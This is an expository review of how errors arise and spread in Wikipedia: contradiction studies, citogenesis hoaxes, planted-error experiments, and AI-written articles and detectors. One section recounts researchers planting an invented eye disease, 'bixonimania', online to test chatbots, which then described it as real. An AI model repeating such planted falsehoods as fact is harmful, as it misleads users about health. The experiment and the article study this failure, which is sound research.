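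Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample, conflicted with another statement. With 99% confidence, the rate for the whole encyclopedia is between 1.6% and 5.0%. The researchers calculate that this amounts to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts. Wikipedia's editors can tag such conflicts, but another study found these tags on only about 1,200 articles, according to *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025), a review of recent research.

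The range from 1.6% to 5.0% allows for chance in choosing the 700 facts but not for contradictions that CLAIRE missed, so the researchers call 3.3% a lower bound. WikiCollide, a dataset of 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia, gives some idea of how many CLAIRE misses. CLAIRE's scores on the test half of WikiCollide imply that it caught about 86% of the known contradictions and that roughly four in ten of its flags were wrong. If it caught the same share in the random sample, the true rate would be about 3.8%. But the researchers had used CLAIRE to help build WikiCollide, so the dataset probably lacks contradictions that CLAIRE can't find, and the true rate could be higher.

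About 35% of the facts in WikiCollide are inconsistent because the researchers deliberately selected suspicious ones, so this figure is not an estimate for Wikipedia. The dataset is more useful for showing what contradictions look like. Of its 331 contradictions, 54.7% are numerical, and 23.0% involve values that differ by just one unit, often a year in a historical article. Another 17.5% are logical contradictions, and 10.6% come from different definitions of a term.

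Deciding what counts as a contradiction takes judgment. One article equates the New York subway's five-cent fare in 1904 with $2 in 2023 money, while another gives a figure equivalent to $1.70. The researchers did not count this as a contradiction, since the $2 may have been rounded. They did count a passage that gave the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, because the article about him gives his birth year as 1902.

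#### The duke who received his title at birth

The false date for the Duke of Châtellerault shows why ordinary fact-checking misses such conflicts. The FEVEROUS dataset contains a claim that François de Bourbon-Montpensier was the first holder of the title in 1492. A fact-checking program searches for the title, finds the table with the wrong date, labels the claim "supported" and stops searching.

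CLAIRE searches further and finds the correct date, 1515, in the text beside the table. Whoever filled in the table probably copied François's birth year from the article about him.

FEVEROUS came out in 2021, so the error is at least that old. Bayer found it still on Wikipedia in late 2025, even though Semnani and colleagues had already published it as an example in their paper.

#### Which subjects have the most contradictions

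Semnani and colleagues also report rates for ten subjects, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. The appendix to their paper describes these as shares of "potentially inconsistent" claims, which suggests that they count everything CLAIRE flagged, including false alarms that people later threw out. They cannot be rates of confirmed contradictions in the random sample, because all ten are higher than the overall rate of 3.3%.

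The subject rates still don't match the overall rate. CLAIRE flagged 44 of the 700 random facts, or 6.3%. Only mathematics has a lower rate, and every other subject is at 9.4% or more. The average could be 6.3% only if more than 80% of the random facts were about mathematics. The subject rates may come from a different set of facts, perhaps from the more prominent articles used for WikiCollide, but the paper says they come from the random sample.

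The ranking may still be informative. History plausibly contains more contradictions than mathematics because it includes many dates and casualty figures. But CLAIRE also wrongly flags differences between historians' interpretations as contradictions, so history may rank first partly because the program makes more mistakes there.

### Why a contradiction is not an error

When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but the other may be true. In the simplest case, where one statement in each pair is false and a random sample is equally likely to pick either, a contradiction rate of 3.3% would mean that about 1.6% of facts are false. The real relationship depends on how often Wikipedia repeats each fact. Suppose that four articles mention when the bridge opened, and that the true year is 1931:

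| Articles giving 1931 | Articles giving 1913 | Statements involved in a contradiction | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

One wrong article puts all four statements in conflict, so the contradiction rate can greatly exceed the error rate. Once all four articles give the false date, 1913, the contradictions disappear and the encyclopedia looks as consistent as it did when every article was right. If only one article had mentioned the year, a false date would never have produced a contradiction.

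A search for contradictions is therefore least likely to find entrenched errors. If an editor notices a conflict and changes the last correct article to match the others, the measured contradiction rate falls but the encyclopedia gets worse. The 3.3% figure is a lower bound on contradictions, but the error rate could be higher or lower.

A second reference work could expose a mistake repeated throughout English Wikipedia, provided it did not get the mistake from Wikipedia. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, is a poor choice for this check. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that Grokipedia's articles were often almost entirely lifted from Wikipedia, and that where they differed, their sourcing was often poor. Agreement between the two is therefore usually little extra evidence that a claim is correct.

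### When language editions disagree

Wikipedia's other language editions are more promising, because their editors write and update many articles separately. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared tables from nine geography articles in English, German, Chinese, Italian and Dutch. It matched the rows through Wikidata, which gives each mountain or lake the same identifier in every language.

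The English edition had 55 tables and the Dutch edition had 10, and some of the articles did not exist in every language. English articles averaged 94.6 references, compared with 4.9 for Dutch articles. In the main tables, 22.9% of columns had missing information.

Cappa and colleagues also describe conflicting values. For the mountain K2, the Chinese table gave a death rate of 29.5% and the Italian one gave 26.5%. The German table listed 80 deaths and 302 ascents, from which the researchers calculated a rate of 26.4%. But 80 divided by 302 is 26.49%, which rounds to 26.5%, so the German and Italian tables agree and only the Chinese one differs.

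The editions also differed on the height of Mount Everest, which was 8,849 metres in the English edition and 8,848 in another. Cappa and colleagues attribute the difference to the mountain's growth of about 2 millimetres a year, but at that rate it would take five centuries to gain a metre. A more likely reason is that one edition had not been updated with the official height of 8,848.86 metres that China and Nepal announced in 2020.

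Both examples show that a mismatch between language editions is only a reason to check, since it can come from rounding or an old survey as easily as from a mistake. Cappa and colleagues call their work a pilot and give no overall error rate, and nine articles about mountains, lakes and earthquakes would be too few to support one. Editions can also agree and still be wrong, because editors sometimes translate articles along with any errors in them.

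### Errors in answer keys

An answer key can be less accurate than the encyclopedia it comes from, which matters to developers who train on stored answers. Semnani and colleagues ran the same kind of search on two datasets. In FEVEROUS, they found contradictions for 7.3% (±0.5 percentage points) of the claims labelled "supported". These claims could have been labelled "refuted" if a different passage had been used as evidence.

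They also tested AmbigQA, whose questions are meant to have a single answer. They turned each question and answer into a statement, looked for contradictions, and found them in 4.0% of the examples, give or take 1.1 points. Like the figure for Wikipedia, these percentages are rates of contradiction, and in some cases the stored answer will be the correct one.

In training, such a conflict acts much like random noise if the verifier sometimes reads the wrong passage and sometimes the right one. If it always finds the wrong passage first, or checks answers against a stored date of 1492, the conflict becomes a fixed error in the reward, even though the corpus also contains the correct date.

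Answer keys contain their makers' labelling mistakes as well as errors from the reference work. In FEVER, which is based on Wikipedia, 8.8% of the examples its creators reviewed had labelling mistakes. If a key had labelling mistakes at that rate and its reference was wrong about 2% of the facts, roughly 10% of its labels would be wrong. A developer who knew only the encyclopedia's accuracy would greatly underestimate how many labels were wrong.

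### How reference errors compare with model errors

There is a good argument that entrenched errors matter little. In the experiment by Tian's team, about 31% of the facts in Llama 2's biographies were wrong before training with a factuality reward. Suppose a reference is wrong about 2% of facts, and training makes the model agree with it completely. Out of 10,000 facts, the model would go from about 3,100 errors to 200, even though it had learned every mistake in the reference. A developer who refused to use Wikipedia because of its errors would be keeping a much less reliable model.

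The benefit is smaller than this, because models trained with factuality rewards have mostly learned to leave out doubtful claims and have learned few new facts. But leaving out doubtful claims also prevents errors, and the argument holds for a model that is wrong far more often than its reference.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia had an article on the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims and refuted 1.2%. For the remaining 30.5%, the Wikipedia article did not contain enough information to decide.

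The 1.2% rate of refuted claims is lower than the rate at which Wikipedia contradicts itself, but the two are not directly comparable because one counts a model's claims and the other counts facts chosen at random from Wikipedia. The 1.2% is also uncertain. In a balanced sample of 99 verdicts, the checking model classified 33 claims as refuted, while a human annotator classified only 24 that way. Still, when Wikipedia has enough information to confirm or refute a claim, the model that made the claim seems to agree with Wikipedia about 98% of the time.

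If a model rarely disagrees with its reference, more of the remaining disagreements may be the reference's fault. The effect is easy to calculate for questions with two possible answers, if the reference is wrong on 2% of them and the model's errors are independent of the reference's:

| Share of questions the model gets wrong | Disagreements per 10,000 questions | Disagreements in which the reference is wrong |
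|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4,040 | 3% |
| 10% | 1,160 | 16% |
| 2% | 392 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 248 | 80% |

When the weakest model disagrees with the reference, siding with the reference is right 97% of the time. For a model as accurate as the reference, it is no better than choosing at random, and for a more accurate model it is usually wrong. A model pretrained on Wikipedia will share some of its errors. Because shared errors cause no disagreement, they would be harder to find, and errors in Wikipedia would cause fewer of the disagreements than the table suggests.

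A reference is not equally accurate on every subject, so an average can hide the same problem within a single model. El Louadi discusses the idea that more popular Wikipedia articles are more reliable because false statements are less likely to survive when more people read them. A study of citations to retracted scientific papers, summarised by Bayer, gives this idea some support. Problematic citations typically stayed in Wikipedia for more than three and a half years, but editors dealt with them sooner in articles that attracted more attention. Attention is clearly not enough by itself, since even articles featured on the main page have contained errors, but an article about a small-town bridge is probably not checked any better.

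Models also tend to know less about obscure subjects, where they most need a reference and Wikipedia is often least able to help. In Saeed and Razniewski's project, the model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and then wrote about subjects mentioned in its own articles, gradually reaching less familiar ones. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the project, reports an audit of 20,092 claims. As the model moved further from its first article, the share of claims that outside evidence supported fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share it refuted stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable.

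On the rarest subjects, 56% of the model's claims were supported and fewer than 2% were refuted, which leaves more than 40% that could be either true or false. The model's accuracy on these subjects could therefore be anywhere from 56% to about 98%. The paper concludes that the model did not make more false claims about rarer subjects, only more claims that the evidence could neither support nor refute, but these figures don't establish that. Nobody can yet say whether a reference with a few percent of errors would be more accurate than the model on these subjects.

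The errors that remain may also be easy to learn. Many of the contradictions in WikiCollide are numbers that differ by one, and a date that is a year off looks plausible. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments on false facts, models learned plausible falsehoods best. When an untrained model gives three different dates on three attempts, the user can see that its answers are unreliable, but a model that states a slightly wrong date with full confidence gives the user no reason to look it up.

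## How false claims have circulated and gained citations

The evidence of how an error spreads from a reference work to a newspaper and returns as a footnote comes from case histories, which reconstruct the path of a false claim afterwards, and from experiments, in which someone plants a claim and tracks where it goes. An audit can't show this path because it only counts the errors in the work at one moment.

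The usual word for the loop is citogenesis, a pun on "cytogenesis", the formation of cells. Randall Munroe coined it in November 2011 in his xkcd comic strip *Citogenesis*. In the strip, a man types into Wikipedia that Steven Chu, a future US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key in a college project. A rushed writer copies the claim into a news story. Readers who doubt the claim flag it, and a passing editor cites the news story to support it. Other writers, who would have ignored an uncited claim, then repeat it because it has a real source. Munroe labels those who copy the claim before it has a citation "careless writers" and those who repeat it afterwards "slightly more careful writers".

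### Four false claims, link by link

On the evening of Sunday 8 February 2009, the day before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economy minister, someone added "Wilhelm" to the first names in his Wikipedia article. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that the tabloid Bild printed the false name on its front page on Monday. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* lists the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the newspaper taz and the television news site heute.de among the other outlets that repeated it. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (12 February 2009) reports that someone removed "Wilhelm" from Wikipedia, but it soon returned with a press story as its source.

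Spiegel Online had less excuse than the others. The news agency DPA had sent it the correct name, but its reporter checked the name only against Wikipedia and published the wrong one.

In the second case, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, in July 2008 to say that people also call it a "Brazilian aardvark". He had made up the name as a private joke and gave no source. On 21 June 2010 The Independent, The Daily Telegraph, the Daily Express and Metro all used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The Express and Metro both put the number in Cumbria at about ten, so the papers were probably covering the same survey, and their agreement was little better evidence than a single report. A Wikipedia editor then cited a newspaper article as support for the name, which also appeared in books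 from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge. Editors removed the name from the Wikipedia article after Eric Randall told the story in The New Yorker in May 2014.

A false claim about who invented the toaster lasted longer still. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a university lecturer warned his class on 6 February 2012 against using Wikipedia as a source, and mentioned that a friend had falsely named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex opened the article and replaced the name with that of Alan MacMasters, the friend sitting next to him, writing that MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. Neither student knew who had really invented it. The Daily Mirror soon included the MacMasters toaster in a list of great British inventions.

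In February 2013 Alex created a separate article about MacMasters and illustrated it with a photograph of himself, edited to look Victorian. He kept adding achievements, including work on lighting for the London Underground, and cited publications that had repeated his claims. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor. In 2018 the Bank of England listed MacMasters among 989 scientists eligible to appear on the £50 note.

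In July 2022, a 15-year-old named Adam wrote on Reddit that the photograph looked edited. Members of Wikipediocracy, a forum that scrutinises Wikipedia, shared his post, and within a day Wikipedia editors had nominated the article for deletion. Collectors and museum curators told the BBC that the first commercially successful electric toaster was probably a General Electric model that Frank Shailor applied to patent in 1909.

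The closest real case to the bridge also involves a wrong year. In 2009 someone gave the release date of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, as 1991 on Wikipedia, and a 2011 BBC article repeated it. People who contacted primary sources heard repeatedly that the watch had come out in 1989. But Wikipedia's editors normally treat the BBC as reliable, and a private reply is not a published source, so the false year was hard to remove. The correct year returned only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, described the mistake in a 2019 story about citogenesis, which editors could cite.

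### What the claims had in common

None of these claims mattered much. Jo Groebel, a media critic, told The Local that it made no difference whether the minister had ten first names and that journalists should have asked about his plans. He had a point, but such errors survive because few people check a detail that seems unimportant. Each claim also seemed plausible in its article. An eleventh name in a list of ten hardly stands out, and 1991 is as believable a year for a digital watch as 1989.

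An invented word, unlike an invented date, can become real through repetition. If enough people call the coati a Brazilian aardvark, it becomes true that some people call it that. In 2007 someone added to Wikipedia's article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of them a "fluffle". Editors removed the word in 2010, but it came back in 2015 with a source from 2011. Several books have since used it, and in 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced it to the 2007 edit. Later use of the word doesn't make the claim about its Canadian history true.

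The source for "fluffle" was published four years after the claim it supported. Something similar happened to the comedian Dave Gorman in 2014, when an anonymous editor wrote that he had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. After someone questioned this, another editor cited an article that The Northern Echo, a regional newspaper, had published after the original edit. Gorman denied the story on his television show in November 2016. When a source is newer than the claim it supports, that is a good reason to look for an earlier one, though it doesn't prove copying, since a journalist may have learned the fact elsewhere.

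People with first-hand knowledge exposed several of these errors. Gorman knew his own career, and the prankster who added "Wilhelm" explained himself on Bildblog, a site that monitors the German press, two days after the edit. The exception is Adam, who knew nothing special about toasters. If Alex had left out the photograph, the hoax might have lasted much longer.

Someone who doubts a claim but has no inside knowledge or lucky clue has to look for an independent source and fail to find one. *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (2014), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, describes such a search. The writer and a more experienced Wikipedia editor, then a graduate student in evolutionary genetics, looked for uses of a suspicious term outside Wikipedia. They traced every use they found back to Wikipedia, and the article about the term was deleted.

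### The cases nobody has found

Counting known cases can't show how common the loop is, because nobody can list a loop that nobody has noticed. Worse, the known cases are a skewed sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 loops concern subjects that many people know about and 1,000 concern obscure ones:

| | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Loops at the start | 100 | 1,000 |
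| Chance that someone exposes a given loop in a year | 20% | 1% |
| Exposed after ten years | 89 | 96 |
| Still hidden after ten years | 11 | 904 |

Nearly all of the surviving loops would concern obscure subjects, but a historian who studied only the exposed cases would conclude that loops affect obscure and well-known subjects about equally.

Jokes are probably also overrepresented among the known cases. A prankster knows what he did, may watch it spread and often wants to tell someone, while an editor who mistypes a date doesn't know about the mistake. El Louadi describes an honest mistake from the age of print. In 1887 the Czech doctor Jaroslav Hlava published an article titled "O úplavici" ("About dysentery"). A German journal printed an abstract that left out Hlava's name and listed the title as the author. Medical writers cited "O. Uplavici" for 50 years, and a major index credited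 him with a doctorate. The researcher Clifford Dobell worked out the story in 1938.

Some hoaxes have survived on Wikipedia for years. El Louadi mentions the Bicholim conflict, an invented war that had an article from 2007 to 2012, and Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god whose article survived until 2015. He writes that the article on the war achieved "Featured Article" status, but it held a lower rank, "good article", which still means a reviewer had examined and approved it.

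Wikipedia's editors keep a public *List of citogenesis incidents*, which is useful for finding examples but contains doubtful ones. On its discussion page, an editor questions an entry about the actor Roger Moore and reports not finding the incident in the cited source. Several publications repeated the claim about Moore, and none of the dated ones predates the edit that supposedly started it. Citogenesis would produce this pattern, but so would a true fact that nobody had put online before. Some entries on the list may therefore not be citogenesis, and an unknown number of real cases are missing.

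### Planting errors in Wikipedia

Experimenters who plant errors know how many there are, so they can measure what share survives. In an early experiment in 2004, Alexander Halavais, a communication researcher, made 13 false changes to Wikipedia, and editors reversed them all within hours. But the changes came from one contributor, so an editor who caught one could easily find the rest.

P. D. Magnus, a philosopher, reported a larger test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). He put 36 invented claims into articles about well-known dead philosophers. Editors removed between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, and Magnus then removed the rest himself. In 2015 Gregory Kohs, a longtime critic of Wikipedia, inserted false statements into 31 articles. About half of the statements were still there after more than two months.

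Together, these tests suggest that most corrections come early. If editors removed 40% of the remaining errors every two days, fewer than 3% would be left after two weeks, yet a far larger share of Kohs's errors survived for two months. The comparison is loose because the two men chose different articles and inserted different false claims, but the pattern is easy to explain. Volunteers and programs check new edits soon after they appear, and an error they miss stays until a reader who knows better notices it. According to the BBC, English Wikipedia has more than 6.5 million articles and fewer than 125,000 regular editors, which is over 50 articles per editor.

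For a developer who copies Wikipedia on a single day, slow corrections matter much more than quick ones. Suppose that each year 100 new errors last two days and 10 last two years. On an average day, Wikipedia would contain about 20 of the long-lived errors and about 0.5 of the short-lived ones. The errors in a snapshot are therefore mostly those that editors are worst at catching, even if editors remove nine out of ten errors within two days.

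These experiments measured only whether the errors survived, which is the first step of the loop. None of them counted how many readers copied the errors, and 48 hours is rarely long enough for a claim to gain a citation. To measure the whole loop, an experimenter would have to leave false statements in a public encyclopedia for years and let journalists and authors spread them, which would harm the people who relied on them.

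### How claims leave Wikipedia

A false claim on Wikipedia can spread even if editors there catch it quickly. When the film composer Maurice Jarre died in March 2009, Shane Fitzgerald, a student at University College Dublin, wanted to see whether journalists would copy from Wikipedia without checking. Within hours he added an invented quotation to Jarre's article, in which the composer described his life as one long soundtrack. Wikipedia's editors removed it because it had no source, but journalists had already copied it. The quotation appeared in The Guardian's obituary and on newspaper websites in Britain, India and Australia. None of the publications noticed for about a month, and they began issuing corrections only after Fitzgerald wrote to them.

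Wikipedia's editors handled the quotation better than the professional journalists did. Their quick response protected later readers of the article, but the copies published elsewhere remained, and an editor might have cited any of them in good faith to restore the quotation. The case shows that a false quotation can gain citable sources within a few hours, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens, because Fitzgerald chose an unusually favourable moment, when many journalists needed something to print about the same person on the same day.

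Scientists' use of Wikipedia is harder to see, because they rarely cite it. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley measured it with a randomized trial, *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017). They commissioned new articles on scientific topics Wikipedia did not yet cover, published a randomly chosen half and withheld the rest. They then compared the wording of both sets with that of later journal papers in the same fields. Wording from the published articles appeared more in those papers than wording from the withheld ones. Because the choice was random, general trends in the field could not explain the difference.

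Thompson and Hanley estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one word in every 300 in related scientific papers. The effect seems to be larger in poorer countries, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Has Become a Science Reference Source*. *Wikipedia and science*, an interview published by CNRS, the French national research organisation, cites the same research as showing that scientific work gains more citations after Wikipedia covers it. Delphine Montagne, the Wikipedia specialist interviewed, welcomes this as a sign of greater visibility. She also notes that Wikipedia suffers when the papers it relies on are poor.

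The trial is the strongest evidence that text on Wikipedia changes the literature that Wikipedia's editors regard as their best source. It also means that circular sourcing through a journal would rarely be visible in the paper's references. But Thompson and Hanley studied the spread of text from new, expert-written articles, and wording may spread more easily than mistakes, since a chemist who borrows a phrase may still check the boiling point next to it. The trial also didn't track whether Wikipedia went on to cite the papers, so it doesn't measure how often circular sourcing occurs.

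### A disease invented to test chatbots

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted about it online. The condition supposedly caused sore eyes and pinkish, discoloured eyelids and resulted from blue light from screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show students where language models get their information.

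The team started with two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first in mid-March. It then uploaded two papers to Preprints.org, which hosts research before peer review, on 26 April and 6 May. Osmanovic Thunström gave the papers named authors and a university so that they would look credible, but she did not expect preprints to end up in language models. The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university did not exist.

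The May paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial in which "fifty made-up individuals" spent up to 12 hours a day under a special lamp. It describes the light as blue but gives wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which people see mostly as green, yellow, orange and red. It sorts patients into skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. It attributes its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, for its work in "advanced trickery". Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles, which creates a false history of earlier research. Two of those are dated 2023, before the team had invented bixonimania.

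Chatbots repeated the claim within weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on an April 2026 Nature news report, describes replies from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched it.

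Some of these replies answered questions that mentioned bixonimania by name. They are weak evidence, because a chatbot may treat any medical-sounding word as real. A comparison with an invented disease that appeared nowhere online would have shown how often that happens. Other replies answered questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Those are more convincing, because a model is very unlikely to generate the word "bixonimania" by chance. Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, and suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

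It is less clear how the claim got into the replies. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, especially Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use. But developers usually take months to train and release a model, and in April 2024 the only planted material was the blog posts and, at the very end of the month, one paper. Experiments that implanted false facts through training also typically needed thousands of documents, and this team had written four. The chatbots more likely found the material by searching the web as they answered, at least in the early replies. That is still a failure, but removing the pages would probably end it, unlike an error entrenched in the model.

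#### The citation in a medical journal

On 27 November 2024 the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 hospital patients in India with dark circles around the eyes. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) found that patients with more severe discolouration reported more screen time. In discussing this result, they cited the May preprint and described bixonimania, the invented disease, as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure".

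The false claim now had support from a peer-reviewed journal, which many readers would trust more than a preprint. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation also made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but companies were replacing their models during the same period, and she gives no before-and-after comparison to separate the two causes.

Nobody has established how the reference got into the paper. Osmanovic Thunström sees such citations as a sign that academics rely on AI tools without reading the sources. A chatbot may well have suggested this one, in which case AI would have helped move the claim from a weak source to a stronger one. The researchers could also have found the preprint through an ordinary search and read only its abstract, which contains few of the jokes. That would be a mistake people made long before AI, as with the citations of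 Dr. Uplavici.

The correction took 16 months. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that Cureus acted after Nature contacted it. The journal's notice of 30 March 2026, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), identifies "three irrelevant references", one of them to a fictitious disease, and states that the editors no longer have confidence in the work. The three researchers disagreed with the decision. Preprints.org withdrew the May paper on 10 April 2026, after the Nature report. Its notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content", which had been more or less disclosed in the paper itself for 23 months.

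Bixonimania spread from blogs and preprints to chatbots and a journal, but there is no report that Wikipedia ever presented it as real. The experiment therefore demonstrates several steps of a loop but not all of them. It also can't show how often such claims succeed, because the team planted only one disease and chose a name that no other text used. A search for that name returned only their own material. By contrast, a false date for a bridge would have to compete with any page that gives the right one.

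Later chatbot responses were more skeptical, though not consistently. When Nature asked ChatGPT about bixonimania shortly before publishing its report, the chatbot's answer was that it was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, its answer described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

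Publicity about the hoax has since spoiled the test. Several chatbots began answering correctly after the Nature report, and Wikipedia now has an article describing bixonimania as fake. A model that rejects the disease today may have become better at judging weak sources, or it may have found an article about the hoax. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to invent several new diseases, plant a different number of documents for each, and keep at least one name off the web. They would also need to test the models with and without web search, and withdraw the documents before anyone cited them.

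## How AI-written text is entering reference works

The researchers who invented bixonimania planted their false claim, but most AI-written text gets into reference works because someone wants to save time, promote a business or win an argument. An editor can paste a model's text into an article, cite web pages that a model wrote, or use a model to translate an article from another language.

### Text pasted into articles

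Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, made an early measurement of the first route. They collected 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 and ran them through two detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. GPTZero is commercial, and its method is secret. Binoculars is open source and relies on the fact that one language model's text tends to be easy for another to predict. It measures how hard the words are for one model to predict, compares that with a baseline calculated from two models' predictions, and treats a low score as a sign of AI.

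Brooks and colleagues set each detector's cutoff so that it would mistakenly flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people were writing with language models. At these cutoffs, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4%, and Binoculars flagged 96, or 3.3%. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate from GPTZero's figure leaves about 4.4%. They call this a lower bound because they could not count the AI-written articles that the detectors missed.

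Both detectors flagged the same 45 articles. If each wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles and their mistakes are unrelated, both should wrongly flag about one human-written article in 10,000, or 0.3 articles in this sample. None of the older articles set off both detectors, which supports the assumption. So nearly all of the 45 probably contained a lot of machine-written text.

Brooks and colleagues read all 45 articles and looked up who had created them. Eight promoted a business, a website or something similar. One of these described an estate in the United Kingdom and its notable former residents, but its links were dead except for a town council page that didn't mention the estate, and one link was labelled "fictional". The house was for sale at the time. Another eight articles pushed a point of view. One user edited an existing article to change the outcome of an Albanian conflict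 from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and within an hour created a new AI-written article about an uprising in the same place. Wikipedia later banned that user for running several accounts. Other articles, on subjects such as fungi and Indian cuisine, seemed to come from knowledgeable people who used a model to help them write. These often had good citations.

On average, though, the flagged English articles had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for all new articles, and about a fifth as many links to other pages relative to their length. Moderators or automatic programs had already put warnings on most of the 45 articles, and some of the articles have since disappeared. AI-written articles therefore probably make up a smaller share of a snapshot than of the articles people submit.

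Later estimates are much higher. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that has looked for AI-written articles on English Wikipedia since 2023, cites estimates from Pangram, another commercial detector. By these estimates, about 20% of new articles and drafts were AI-written in late 2025, and 15% to 16% in early 2026.

The detectors differ, and the later estimates include drafts, many of which never become articles, so these figures don't show that the share quadrupled in little more than a year. The fall in early 2026 is also hard to interpret. Editors may have used models less as the rules tightened, learned to hide their use better, or moved to newer models whose text Pangram recognised less often. It seems safe to conclude that AI-written text had become common among new submissions by late 2025. But new submissions are a small part of Wikipedia, and most of its articles predate chatbots,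 so models must have written a far smaller share of its text as a whole.

### What a detector can establish

How much a flag means depends on how common AI-written text is among the pages someone checks. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. People can also do the detecting. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, the group's advice for volunteers, research shows that heavy users of language models can tell whether a model wrote an article about 90% of the time. If that rate applies equally to AI-written and human-written pages, the results look like this:

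| Share of pages that a model wrote | Correct flags from the detector | Correct flags from the experienced person |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 69% |
| 5% | 81% | 32% |
| 1% | 45% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 1% |

A flag is therefore fairly good evidence of AI writing in a recent draft, but it is probably a false alarm on an old article chosen at random. Even an experienced volunteer who is right 90% of the time would wrongly accuse many editors if few of the pages they checked were written with AI.

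Wiki Education, a US organisation that helps university classes contribute to Wikipedia, tested Pangram on years of old student work before adopting it. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), a report on a panel discussion, Pangram flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. This is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags human student writing, but it doesn't show how much AI-written text Pangram misses, since that work contained none.

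Some people are flagged for AI-written text that they did not add. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, traced a few of her students' flags to AI-written text that was already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing. Brooks and colleagues note that the AI-text detector Binoculars also tends to misclassify passages from its own models' training data, which included Wikipedia.

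Even a perfect detector would only identify who or what wrote a sentence. Human editors and models can both get a date right or wrong. A factuality reward should depend on whether the sentence is true, so someone has to check it against evidence.

### Checking flagged text against its sources

*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education's review of 2025, describes how staff routinely spot-checked new editors' citations to make sure that a model had not invented them. Invented citations are fairly easy to catch because a search for the title finds nothing, but it is harder to catch a real source that doesn't contain the claim, since someone has to read it.

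Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer and a longtime Wikipedia editor, told the panel that current models can write accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. He said that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, checked the passages that Pangram flagged in his students' work. Wiki Education reports that he found every one failed verification in some way.

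Wunsch's result needs a comparison with human writing, because one unsupported sentence is enough for a passage to fail, and people write unsupported sentences too. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* found that about 30% of the claims examined in Wikipedia biographies had no support in their accessible sources. To separate the effect of AI from ordinary carelessness, someone would have to check human-written student passages just as strictly, without knowing which passages were written by AI.

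Volunteers found that a model had written part of the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, with references in German and French. The references were real, but they did not support the text, and the French one was about a different creature. A reader who knew neither German nor French would have had little reason to doubt a specialised claim with specialised sources. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the clean-up effort, takes the example from the volunteers' project page.

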